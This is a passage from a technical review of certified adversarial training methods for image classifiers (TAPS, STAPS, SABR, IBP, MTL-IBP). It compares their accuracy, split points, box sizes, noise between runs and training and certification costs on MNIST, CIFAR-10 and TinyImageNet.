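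TAPS accuracy depends on where the latent box lies, so the same network has a different TAPS accuracy at each split. If training succeeds, the network trained with four attacked layers should have the best TAPS accuracy when the test also attacks four layers, because its training targeted that split. The researchers tested this by measuring each trained network at other splits as well as its own. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training and testing at the same split gave the best results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with one attacked layer had the best TAPS accuracy at every test split.

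Good weights for the earlier splits therefore exist, but training at those splits failed to find them. Similarly, in the comparison of hBox with IBP in the account of convex relaxations, training with the tighter relaxation produced worse weights than training with the looser one.

The test has a weakness, because training minimizes the product of the TAPS and IBP losses rather than maximizing TAPS accuracy. A network could do well on the product but have lower TAPS accuracy because of the IBP factor, which is the first of the two suggested causes. If the IBP loss simply dominated, however, training should produce a network close to the IBP-trained one. With two attacked layers, the network is worse than the IBP-trained one on all three measures, and by more than five points on interval certification, the measure most directly tied to the IBP loss. This suggests that the cause is difficulty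 with optimization.

The IBP loss seems to matter more at the large radius, though. With six attacked layers at 8/255, intervals alone certify 87% of the images that MN-BaB can certify, compared with 41% at 2/255. Wide input boxes grow into very wide output boxes, and a network has to keep its bounds fairly tight to reduce the IBP loss. Mao and colleagues offer both causes as a hypothesis, and both may well be at work. Varying w at each split would test them more directly.

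### MNIST and TinyImageNet

MNIST gives the attacked segment less to improve, because IBP training already comes close to the ceiling.

| ReLU layers attacked | Natural, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | By IBP alone, 0.1 | Natural, 0.3 | Certified, 0.3 | By IBP alone, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.87% | 98.13% | 97.83% | 97.60% | 93.15% | 93.08% |
| 1 | 99.06% | 98.31% | 96.27% | 97.94% | 93.62% | 92.76% |
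| 2 | 99.16% | 98.25% | 87.82% | 98.16% | 93.55% | 91.85% |
| 3 | 99.19% | 98.39% | 62.83% | 98.63% | 93.03% | 89.40% |
| 4 | 99.28% | 98.03% | 4.75% | 98.70% | 93.44% | 89.52% |
| 5 | 99.22% | 98.17% | 9.76% | 98.63% | 93.26% | 89.15% |
| 6 | 99.09% | 98.27% | 81.89% | 98.88% | 92.70% | 85.03% |

At ε = 0.3, attacking more layers mainly raises natural accuracy, by 1.3 points from one end of the table to the other. Certified accuracy changes little until the last row. At ε = 0.1, neither measure changes by more than half a point, but the accuracy certified by intervals falls to 4.75% with four attacked layers and is back at 81.89% with six. Mao and colleagues do not explain this recovery, which shows that attacking more layers does not always loosen the bounds. The results also show that the tightness of the bounds matters little on an easy problem with a strong verifier, which certified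 about 98% of the images for both networks.

For TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues tried only one and two attacked layers, with both TAPS and STAPS (the variant that starts from a smaller input box).

| Method | ReLU layers attacked | Natural | Certified | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPS | 1 | 28.34% | 20.82% | 3.5 days |
| TAPS | 2 | 27.02% | 20.84% | 10.9 days |
| STAPS | 1 | 28.75% | 22.04% | 4.1 days |
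| STAPS | 2 | 28.98% | 22.16% | 10.0 days |

Attacking a second layer made training two and a half to three times as long, and certified accuracy barely changed. With TAPS, natural accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Mao and colleagues used the two-layer version of STAPS for their main results. CTBENCH later got 22.31% with one attacked layer, so the extra six days of training seem to have brought no benefit.

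The steep increase in training time follows from the separate attacks for each class. CTBENCH estimates the cost of TAPS per batch as

2t + K · (M + 1) · (T − t),

where T is the cost of ordinary training for the whole network, t is the part of it that falls in the bounded segment, K is the number of classes and M is the number of attack steps, counting restarts. The bounded segment costs twice as much as in ordinary training, once for each bound. The attacked segment costs K(M + 1) times as much. For ten classes and 24 steps, the numbers that CTBENCH used on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, that is a factor of 250. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so even a few steps make every extra attacked layer expensive.

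Measured training times follow the same trend. On CIFAR-10, using the same number of epochs and type of graphics processor, Mao and colleagues took 7.5 hours to train a network with one attacked layer at radius 8/255 and 39 hours to train one with five attacked layers at radius 2/255. Certification took 7.5 and 46 hours respectively, although some of that difference comes from the radius rather than the split.

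### How tight should the bounds be?

Comparing whole training methods by propagation tightness also shows the opposite behaviour at small and large radii. Propagation tightness, the ratio from the first section, is the radius of the smallest possible output box divided by the radius of the IBP box. The smallest box is too hard to compute for a real network, so the definition replaces the network with the linear function it equals near the given image.

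On the small network near the input (0.5, 0), every ReLU is active and d equals 2x₁ − 2x₂ − 3.5. If each input can change by up to a small amount ε, d can change by up to 4ε. IBP doubles the radius at each of the three affine layers, which gives 8ε, so the tightness is 0.5.

CTBENCH examined how tightness relates to certified accuracy in networks from different certified training methods. At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was perfectly negative: networks with looser interval bounds had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the large radii, 0.3 and 8/255, the correlation was unclear. The network with the highest certified accuracy was not necessarily the loosest, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. Networks trained for a large radius were also much tighter overall.

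These comparisons cover only a few methods, which differ in many ways besides tightness, so they cannot show that looser bounds cause higher accuracy. The split experiments are a cleaner test because they change one setting of a single method. If we use the accuracy certified by intervals alone as a proxy for tightness, their results agree with CTBENCH on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, looser networks are almost always better, while at 8/255, the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy.

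A plausible reason is that over-regularization is the main problem at small radii. The true reachable set is small there, and a good verifier can handle loose bounds, so allowing cancelling weights improves the network. At large radii, many more neurons could switch within the allowed region, and a network without tight bounds soon becomes too hard to train or verify. CTBENCH concludes that reducing regularization helps when done "cleverly", especially at small radii, and can lower certified accuracy when done badly. At 2/255, an earlier split doesn't achieve all of the possible gain. Intervals alone certify 28.22% of images on CTBENCH's TAPS network and only 0.72% on its STAPS network, yet the STAPS network's certified accuracy is almost three points higher.

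### Which differences are larger than the noise?

Mao and colleagues ran most settings once, because some took up to ten days on one graphics processor. They repeated a few of the best ones three times, and CTBENCH did the same with its own versions at the same splits. Readers can judge differences in the tables against the standard deviations from these repeats.

| Setting | Certified accuracy with 1 to 6 layers attacked | Standard deviation, TAPS paper | Standard deviation, CTBENCH |
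|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.03% to 98.39% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.70% to 93.62% | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 57.39% to 61.56% | not given | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 33.12% to 35.10% | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and an earlier split might be less stable than the splits that were repeated. Kaulen and colleagues, who tuned several other certified training methods, ignore differences of less than half a point, the largest standard deviation they saw over three runs.

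The rise at 2/255 is real by any of these standards. Whether five or six attacked layers is better remains unclear, since 61.56% and 61.11% differ by less than half a point. On MNIST at 0.3, natural accuracy rises by far more than the spread between runs, and the lower certified accuracy with six attacked layers is probably real too. The certified accuracies at 0.1 are too close to rank the splits with any confidence.

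The peak at 8/255 is the most doubtful result. Over three repeats, certified accuracy with one attacked layer averaged 34.57%, half a point below the published 35.10% and almost identical to the 34.60% of IBP training. CTBENCH also reports similar averages for the two methods, 34.89% for TAPS and 34.99% for IBP. Attacking one layer at this radius therefore does not measurably improve certified accuracy, though it does seem to raise natural accuracy by about a point (49.82% compared with 48.74% in CTBENCH). Certified accuracy with two and three attacked layers falls to 33.12%, about three standard deviations below the average over the three repeats, so this drop is probably real.

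Selection may also favor the published splits. CTBENCH reports that earlier papers give the best of three runs. If Mao and colleagues did this only for the splits they finally chose and ran the others once, the chosen splits have an advantage. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the published split has the highest certified accuracy on the test set. Choosing the best of seven networks by test accuracy makes it look slightly better than it is. Kaulen and colleagues measured this effect for other settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Every method had a worse trade-off between natural and certified accuracy when they tuned it on held-out training images instead of the test set.

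### Choosing a split in practice

At a small radius on a problem of CIFAR-10's difficulty, the evidence supports attacking most of the network if a complete verifier is available and the longer training time is acceptable. At a large radius, attacking one layer is a sensible default because it takes the least training time and the results don't show that attacking more layers improves certified accuracy. With 200 classes, the training times are a strong reason to attack only one layer at any radius.

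The best place to split the network changes if natural accuracy also matters. On MNIST at 0.3, going from one to four attacked layers raises natural accuracy by 0.76 points and lowers certified accuracy by 0.18. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacking six layers gives about two points more natural accuracy than the average over repeated runs with one attacked layer, with nearly the same certified accuracy. Someone who needs both kinds of accuracy might prefer these networks to the published ones.

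The best split may also depend on the other settings, but the two large retuning studies did not examine this. CTBENCH kept the published TAPS splits, used one attacked layer for STAPS everywhere, and tuned other settings, including w, around them. After this tuning, the certified accuracy of TAPS at 2/255 was 61.27%, about the same as before, while most other methods improved. Kaulen and colleagues did not include TAPS or STAPS, but they found that settings interact strongly in the methods they tuned, which is a reason to search over the split and w together.

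Searching for the best split requires a measure that is fair to every split. At 2/255, selecting by interval certification would lead to IBP training, the worst of the seven options. TAPS accuracy can be compared between networks only if they are all tested with the same split. A complete verifier with a short time limit is probably the best compromise. For the methods that Kaulen and colleagues tuned on CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which configurations offered the best trade-offs. At 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the verification time for their SABR networks from 1,585 hours to 227.

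## What does STAPS add by starting from a smaller input box?

Moving the split point relaxes training only in the layers after it. The layers before it still propagate a box around the whole set of allowed inputs. STAPS relaxes training in those layers too by starting from a smaller box, which it takes from SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), a method Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022.

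### How SABR places its box

SABR first runs PGD on the whole network to find an allowed input with a high loss. It then draws a box of radius τ around that input, where τ is a fixed fraction of ε, and propagates only this box with IBP. If part of the box falls outside the allowed region, SABR moves the centre inwards until the box fits. The centre moves by at most τ in each coordinate, so the box still contains the input that PGD found. For example, with ε = 2/255 and a ratio τ/ε of 0.1, τ is 0.2/255, and the centre can differ from the image by at most 1.8/255 in each coordinate.

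Mao and colleagues write the loss as

L_SABR = max over x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε − τ of L_IBP(x′, y, τ),

where L_IBP(x′, y, τ) is the IBP loss of the box with centre x′ and radius τ. The trainer doesn't solve this maximization. It computes the IBP loss once, for the box that the attack selected. Setting τ = 0 gives PGD training, and τ = ε gives IBP training.

At a ratio of 0.1, the box is a tenth as wide as the allowed region in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 input values, so it covers 10⁻³⁰⁷² of that region's volume. The box's position matters a great deal. Müller and colleagues tried several positions on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with a ratio of 0.05, and ran certification on the first 1,000 test images.

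| Position of the small box | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Around the attack's result, moved inwards to fit | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Around the attack's result, allowed to stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Around the result of a single-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Centred on the image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random | 84.1% | 28.3% |

Without an attack to place the box, certified accuracy falls by more than half. Even a single-step attack recovers most of the loss.

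### Why add a latent attack?

An affine layer widens a small box by the same factor as a large one. SABR starts with a smaller box but doesn't change these factors. If every layer widened the box tenfold, starting with a tenth of the width would delay the growth by just one layer.

ReLU layers increase the benefit of a smaller box. Suppose a neuron's interval before the ReLU has centre −1 and radius 2, so the output interval is [0, 1]. Halving the radius to 1 keeps the neuron off, and the output is exactly 0. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows faster than the input radius if the centres are more often negative than positive, as they usually are in trained networks. The errors still build up with depth.

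Mao and colleagues argue that SABR has to compromise on τ, because a value small enough for the later layers puts too little constraint on the early layers, where the box is still tiny, and a larger value constrains the later layers too much. In STAPS, the small box loosens the constraint on the whole network, and the latent attack loosens it further in the later layers.

Growth rates that Müller and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 support part of this argument. In a PGD-trained network, the first layer multiplied the width of boxes by 4.56 on average and the last layer by 40.07, compared with 0.73 and 34.32 in a SABR-trained network. SABR's factor was therefore about 84% lower in the first layer but only 14% lower in the last, so a latent attack still had a lot of error to avoid. However, the low factor in the first layer is not evidence that SABR regularizes early layers too little.

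### The STAPS algorithm

For each training image, STAPS does the following:

1. It attacks the whole network with PGD, searching all allowed inputs for one with a high cross-entropy loss.
2. It places a box of radius τ around the result, moved inwards if necessary.
3. It propagates this box through the bounded segment with IBP, which gives a latent box.
4. It attacks the later layers inside the latent box, once per wrong class as in TAPS, which gives L_STAPS.
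5. It also propagates the small box through the rest of the network with IBP, which gives L_SABR.
6. It multiplies the two losses and updates both segments, using the gradient connector at the split.

The input attack selects which part of the allowed region to bound, and training treats its result as fixed, as in ordinary PGD training. The latent attack then estimates the later layers' worst-case output within the resulting latent box.

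The loss is

L = L_STAPS · L_SABR,

whereas TAPS multiplies its latent-attack loss by the IBP loss of the full input box. Keeping that factor would have forced the early layers to produce tight bounds for the full box after all, undoing much of the relaxation. In CTRAIN, the same function computes both methods' losses, and a setting called "propagation" switches between IBP and SABR.

### The small network again

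The two-input network from the earlier sections has ε = 1 and a true worst case of d = −0.5. Suppose the input attack finds the worst input, (1, −0.5), and the latent attack searches its box completely.

| Ratio τ/ε | Highest d according to SABR | Highest d according to STAPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first row shows IBP and TAPS. The latent attack halves the estimate at a ratio of 0.75 but makes no difference at 0.5 or below, because the smaller input box has already removed the corner of the latent box where IBP and the latent attack give different results. The two reductions overlap on this network, so only measurements can show how far they add up in a deeper one.

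### Why a perfect latent search would not be enough

STAPS can underestimate the worst case in two ways. The latent attack may miss the worst point in its box, as in TAPS. STAPS also ignores every allowed input outside the small box, and those inputs may produce activations outside the latent box, which even a perfect search of that box would miss.

On the small network, an input attack that starts at (0, 0.5) stalls there because the gradient is zero. With a ratio of 0.25, the small box around that point covers x₁ from −0.25 to 0.25 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.75. Throughout this box, z₂ is 0 and d is −3.5, so even a perfect latent search returns −3.5, which is 3 below the true worst case. TAPS with a perfect search would return 0.5.

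The loss would be sound if the trainer could solve the maximization in the SABR formula, since every allowed input lies in at least one of the small boxes. The trainer only approximates that maximization with the input attack. If the attack finds the input with the highest cross-entropy loss, a perfect latent search gives a STAPS loss at least that high. But the network can classify that input correctly, as the account of separate attacks per class showed. Misclassified inputs may then lie outside the small box, and some of the estimated logit differences may be too low.

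Müller and colleagues compared SABR's estimates with exact values for 100 MNIST images, using small networks and a ratio of 0.1. The estimates often fell below the true worst case, but on average they were closer to it than those from IBP or a stronger PGD attack. In STAPS, both factors of the loss start from the small box, so neither is a guaranteed upper bound, whereas the IBP factor in TAPS always is.

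### Do the two methods relax different layers?

Mao and colleagues describe the latent attack on their poster as "orthogonal" to the choice of input box. To test this, they measured how much the latent attack lowers the estimate when the input box stays the same. On the small MNIST networks from their comparison with exact values, they subtracted the TAPS bounds from the IBP bounds, and the STAPS bounds from the SABR bounds. A small difference means that intervals are nearly exact in the later layers, which suggests that training has constrained those layers heavily.

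The differences were distributed similarly for the full box and the small box, apart from their scale, so the latent attack still removes error when the input box is small. The differences were much smaller in SABR-trained networks than in TAPS-trained ones, and largest after STAPS training. This supports the claim that SABR leaves the later layers heavily constrained. However, Mao and colleagues show the distributions only as plots, and the networks have only three layers.

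CTBENCH, by Mao and colleagues, reports similar evidence for the seven-layer network. They estimated a lower bound on the share of unstable neurons on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by sampling inputs, and an upper bound using intervals. They also certified the networks with two quick methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP (which adds tighter final bounds).

| Training method | Unstable neurons, sampled | Unstable neurons, by intervals | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP |
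|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97% | 1.26% | 54.22% | 54.57% |
| TAPS | 1.00% | 1.68% | 28.22% | 50.14% |
| SABR | 1.37% | 2.82% | 12.12% | 44.79% |
| STAPS | 1.32% | 2.64% | 0.72% | 30.92% |

The SABR and STAPS networks have almost the same share of unstable neurons, yet interval bounds certify 12.12% of images on the SABR network and 0.72% on the STAPS network. We would expect this if the latent attack mainly loosens the bounds at the end of the network. The last hidden layer has only 512 of the roughly 230,000 ReLU neurons, so it hardly affects the overall share, but errors in its bounds directly affect the logits.

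The two networks used the same ratio but differed in other settings. The STAPS network had a stronger penalty on large weights, and the SABR network's loss gave 30% of the weight to unperturbed images. Both differences should, if anything, have made the STAPS network's bounds the tighter ones. (With MN-BaB, the STAPS network's certified accuracy was still slightly higher than the SABR network's.)

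### How small should the box be?

The best ratio of τ to ε varies widely between settings.

| Setting | SABR, original | STAPS, original | SABR, CTBENCH | STAPS, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

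On CIFAR-10, the original STAPS box has a radius of 0.2/255 at the small perturbation radius and 5.6/255 at the large one. This difference fits the split experiments, in which relaxing more of the network raised certified accuracy only at the small perturbation radius. The perturbation radius isn't the only factor, because TinyImageNet has the smallest one but a ratio of 0.6. At a ratio of 0.9, STAPS is close to TAPS.

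The original STAPS ratios match SABR's everywhere except on TinyImageNet, so Mao and colleagues may have reused most of them. If the latent attack already relaxes the later layers, STAPS should need a larger box than SABR to keep a network certifiable. The retuned ratios differ in two settings, and both fit this expectation. But CTBENCH only raised the ratio from its published value, in steps of 0.1, when a large gap remained between adversarial and certified accuracy, so a smaller box might have worked better in some settings.

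They also measured how natural and certified accuracy change with the ratio for STAPS on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As the box shrinks from the full region, both accuracies rise at first, then certified accuracy falls sharply while natural accuracy keeps rising. SABR's curve has the same shape. The two accuracies therefore trade off only when the box is smaller than the size that gives the highest certified accuracy. The CTBENCH team chose settings for certified accuracy and treated gains in natural accuracy as a bonus, so someone who values natural accuracy more might prefer a smaller box.

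### Shrinking the ReLU outputs

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even a ratio of 0.1 did not loosen training enough, so Müller and colleagues also shrank the output intervals of unstable ReLUs during training. If such a ReLU's input has upper bound u, IBP gives the output interval [0, u], which they replaced with [0, 0.8u]. They left stable neurons unchanged. CTBENCH uses the same factor only for SABR and STAPS at this radius, although it describes the factor as applying to the output box of every ReLU.

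On the small network with a ratio of 0.25 and a successful input attack, the shrinking lowers the upper bound of z₁ from 0.75 to 0.6. STAPS's estimate of the highest d falls from 0 to −0.15, which is more accurate here because the true worst case is still −0.5. But an input in the small box can produce z₁ = 0.75, which the shrunken latent box excludes. At this radius, STAPS therefore has a third way to underestimate the worst case, which would remain even if both attacks were perfect.

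In CTBENCH, the best training radius for certification at 2/255 was 3/255 for both SABR and STAPS. With a ratio of 0.1, the small box extends 0.3/255 on either side of its centre, which can be 2.7/255 away from the image, so the box can lie entirely outside the region that the verifier later checks. Training on such a box aims for more robustness than certification requires, which is the opposite of what shrinking the ReLU outputs does. Neither study measures the effect of the shrinking separately, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy of STAPS at 2/255 depends on it.

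## How do these methods compare when all are tuned equally, and what do they cost?

When TAPS and STAPS appeared in 2023, they had the highest published certified accuracy in several settings. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues reported 22.16% for STAPS, compared with 20.46% for SABR and 17.87% for IBP. On MNIST, TAPS came first at both radii, with 98.39% at 0.1 and 93.62% at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, STAPS reached 62.98%, compared with 62.84% for SABR, 60.5% for COLT and 52.85% for IBP.

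CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was the exception. SABR (35.13%), TAPS (35.10%) and IBP (34.97%) were nearly level, and SortNet was well ahead with 40.39%. SortNet is a special architecture, not a way of training ordinary ReLU networks. Its outputs can never change by more than the largest change to any input value, which makes robustness easy to prove. STAPS beat SortNet in every other setting, but none of the ReLU networks discussed below comes close to SortNet's result at 8/255.

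For this comparison, Mao and colleagues copied the figures for all the other methods from earlier papers. Some leads were also tiny. STAPS was 0.14 points ahead of SABR at 2/255, but over three repeated runs it averaged 62.72%, slightly below SABR's published result.

### Why copied results misled

The copied figures depended on more than the training methods. In CTBENCH (ICML 2025), Mao and colleagues point out that earlier papers used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and tuned their settings too little. For example, IBP's 52.85% at 2/255 was about three points too low, probably mostly because of the weaker verifier mentioned with the split experiments.

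Published code also contained faults in batch normalization. CNN7, the seven-layer network in these comparisons, has a batch normalization layer before every ReLU layer. Each batch normalization layer subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation, and during training both statistics normally come from the current batch of images. A certified training step runs the network several times on the same batch to compute the attack, the bounds, and sometimes the loss on unperturbed images. In some implementations, the attack and the robust loss used running averages over past batches, while the loss on unperturbed images used statistics from the current batch, so one update could combine the losses of two slightly different networks.

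Another fault affected batches too large for memory. The trainer processes such a batch in parts and adds up the gradients. The code computed separate statistics for each part, and these were less reliable because they covered fewer images. The CTBENCH code computes the statistics once, from all the unperturbed images in the batch, and uses them for everything.

How much these repairs matter is uncertain. For IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The CTBENCH code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% after further tuning, so tuning seems to have brought most of the gain. The comparison is imperfect because the published figure was the best of three runs and the repaired code allows settings that the old code could not use.

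On a smaller five-layer network, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.88% with the CTBENCH code and 81.81% with an older codebase. But both runs used settings tuned for CTBENCH, which put the older code at a disadvantage. Kaulen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the way the statistics are handled makes a decisive difference. They kept the older ways and still matched or beat CTBENCH's results in most settings.

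### One codebase for every method

The CTBENCH team retrained each method on the same network, tuned it systematically, and verified the results with MN-BaB, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. They trained some networks for longer than the TAPS paper did, using 240 epochs instead of 160 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 160 instead of 80 on TinyImageNet. They found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted, so they tuned the penalty on large weights. For IBP at 2/255, a small penalty raised certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, and one five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%.

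The comparison includes MTL-IBP (2024), which trains on a weighted sum of the PGD loss and the IBP loss of the whole network:

L = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP.

MTL-IBP weights the IBP loss by α and the PGD loss by 1 − α, so α = 0 gives PGD training and α = 1 gives IBP training. It has no split point, latent attack or gradient connector. The best α in CTBENCH was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the attack also covered twice the usual radius, and 0.5 at the large radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the two-input network from the earlier sections, the PGD loss is 0.47 if the attack finds the worst input, and the IBP loss is 1.70. With α = 0.41, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.97, the same as the TAPS loss after a complete latent search, but the gradients of the MTL-IBP and TAPS losses still differ.

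Each cell gives natural accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in per cent.

| Setting | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.11 / 98.47 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
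| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 28.64 / 21.58 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

TAPS has the highest certified accuracy on MNIST at both radii. MTL-IBP is first everywhere else, narrowly on CIFAR-10 and by more than five points on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP also has the highest natural accuracy in every row, tied with STAPS on MNIST at radius 0.3.

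Retraining IBP shrank most of the advantage TAPS and STAPS had over it. The next table gives their lead in percentage points of certified accuracy.

| Setting | TAPS, 2023 | TAPS, CTBENCH | STAPS, 2023 | STAPS, CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.41 | −0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.71 | 5.28 | 10.13 | 8.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
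| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.95 | 1.76 | 4.29 | 2.49 |

The lead nearly disappears at the two large radii but remains substantial for both methods at 2/255. This fits the earlier finding that relaxing the bounds helps most at small radii.

Some of the gains in CTBENCH came with lower natural accuracy. For STAPS at 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 1.2 points from its 2023 value, but natural accuracy fell by 2.7. CTBENCH tuned for certified accuracy, so the table shows one point on each method's trade-off, which may not be the one a user would choose.

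### Which gaps are larger than the noise?

The CTBENCH team also trained each method three times. This table gives the average certified accuracy and its standard deviation, in per cent.

| Setting | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.25 ± 0.03 | 98.42 ± 0.03 | 98.50 ± 0.04 | 98.38 ± 0.10 | 98.31 ± 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.82 ± 0.10 | 93.64 ± 0.06 | 93.90 ± 0.11 | 93.60 ± 0.05 | 93.82 ± 0.21 |
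| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 61.37 ± 0.09 | 63.96 ± 0.27 | 64.00 ± 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.99 ± 0.28 | 34.97 ± 0.62 | 34.89 ± 0.40 | 35.32 ± 0.25 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.87 ± 0.19 | 21.14 ± 0.20 | 21.54 ± 0.22 | 22.03 ± 0.25 | 27.49 ± 0.21 |

On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS leads IBP by 0.25 points, far more than the variation between runs. It leads SABR by only 0.08 points, or eight of the 10,000 test images, which three runs are barely enough to establish. At 0.3, TAPS is probably better than SABR and STAPS, but its 0.08-point lead over IBP and MTL-IBP could easily be due to chance.

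At 2/255, STAPS and MTL-IBP are tied, more than two points ahead of TAPS. SABR is close enough to the first two that its rank is uncertain. At 8/255, the five averages lie within half a point of each other. STAPS has the highest average but had the lowest certified accuracy of the five in the single runs, so the ranking at this radius means very little. MTL-IBP's lead on TinyImageNet is more than 20 times the standard deviation.

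The methods differ more clearly in natural accuracy. At 8/255, the averages were 53.72% for MTL-IBP, 52.51% for SABR, 51.46% for STAPS, 49.82% for TAPS and 48.74% for IBP, and no standard deviation exceeded half a percentage point. The benefit of mixed losses at a large radius therefore appears in natural accuracy.

The methods also succeed and fail on largely the same images. The team counted how many of six networks, one from each of these methods and one from CROWN-IBP, could be certified on each image. On MNIST at 0.3, all six succeeded on 9,180 of the 10,000 test images and none succeeded on 452. If the networks failed independently, the expected counts would be 6,816 and zero. The TAPS network failed on 605 images, and at most 153 of those were certified for any other network.

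### What training costs

CTBENCH also gives formulas for the computation the other methods need, similar to the earlier one for TAPS. T is again the computation needed for ordinary training, t is the part of T used by the bounded segment, K is the number of classes, and M is the number of attack steps.

| Method | Cost per batch |
|---|---|
| IBP | 2T |
| SABR and MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) |
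| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T |

Only the formulas for TAPS and STAPS include K, because these methods run a separate latent attack for each class. Suppose the attacked segment accounts for 1% of T, and each attack takes one step from each of three starting points, as in CTBENCH's TinyImageNet runs. With ten classes, the latent attacks take 0.4T and TAPS takes about 2.4T in total. With TinyImageNet's 200 classes, the latent attacks take 8T and the total is about 10T. SABR and MTL-IBP take 5T in both cases.

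The measured times are in hours on one graphics processor, with training listed first and certification second. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet were run on a different processor model than the other settings, so times are comparable only within a row.

| Setting | IBP | SABR | TAPS | STAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 5.0 / 1.7 | 10.6 / 1.7 | 6.9 / 1.9 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
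| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.7 / 8.9 | 2.7 / 14.4 | 2.0 / 13.1 | 3.9 / 14.2 | 1.5 / 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3.3 / 36 | 6.7 / 44 | 31 / 31 | 12.5 / 83 | 10 / 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 11.4 / 18 | 9.2 / 11 | 27.5 / 11.7 | 6.1 / 15.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19 / 1.4 | 31 / 5.0 | 78 / 4.2 | 92 / 7.2 | 42 / 1.4 |

TAPS takes especially long to train at 2/255 because it attacks five ReLU layers in that setting. STAPS attacks only one and trains in less than half the time. With ten classes and a single attacked ReLU layer, TAPS can be faster than SABR, which has to attack the whole network. TAPS was faster on MNIST at 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

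Mao and colleagues' original STAPS run on TinyImageNet, with two attacked ReLU layers, took 861,639 seconds, or about ten days. CTBENCH's version, with one attacked layer, took less than four days.

### Why certification is expensive

Certification can take longer than training. The original STAPS network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 13 hours to train and 4.6 days to certify. In CTBENCH, training took 12.5 hours and certification took 83 hours. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute, then runs MN-BaB only on the images that remain undecided. Networks trained with mixed losses leave many such images.

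For MTL-IBP at 2/255, interval bounds alone certified 0.62% of test images, CROWN-IBP certified 23.31% and MN-BaB certified 64.41%. Using CROWN-IBP as the final verifier would reverse much of the ranking, with IBP training first (54.57%), TAPS second (50.14%) and MTL-IBP last.

This reversal depends on how the network was tuned and which fast verifier is used. Kaulen and colleagues retrained MTL-IBP with the settings from its original paper and certified 50.09% of images with CROWN, which takes more computation than CROWN-IBP but needs no branching. TAPS certified about the same share with CROWN-IBP, but the MTL-IBP network's natural accuracy was 80.04%, more than five points higher than the TAPS network's.

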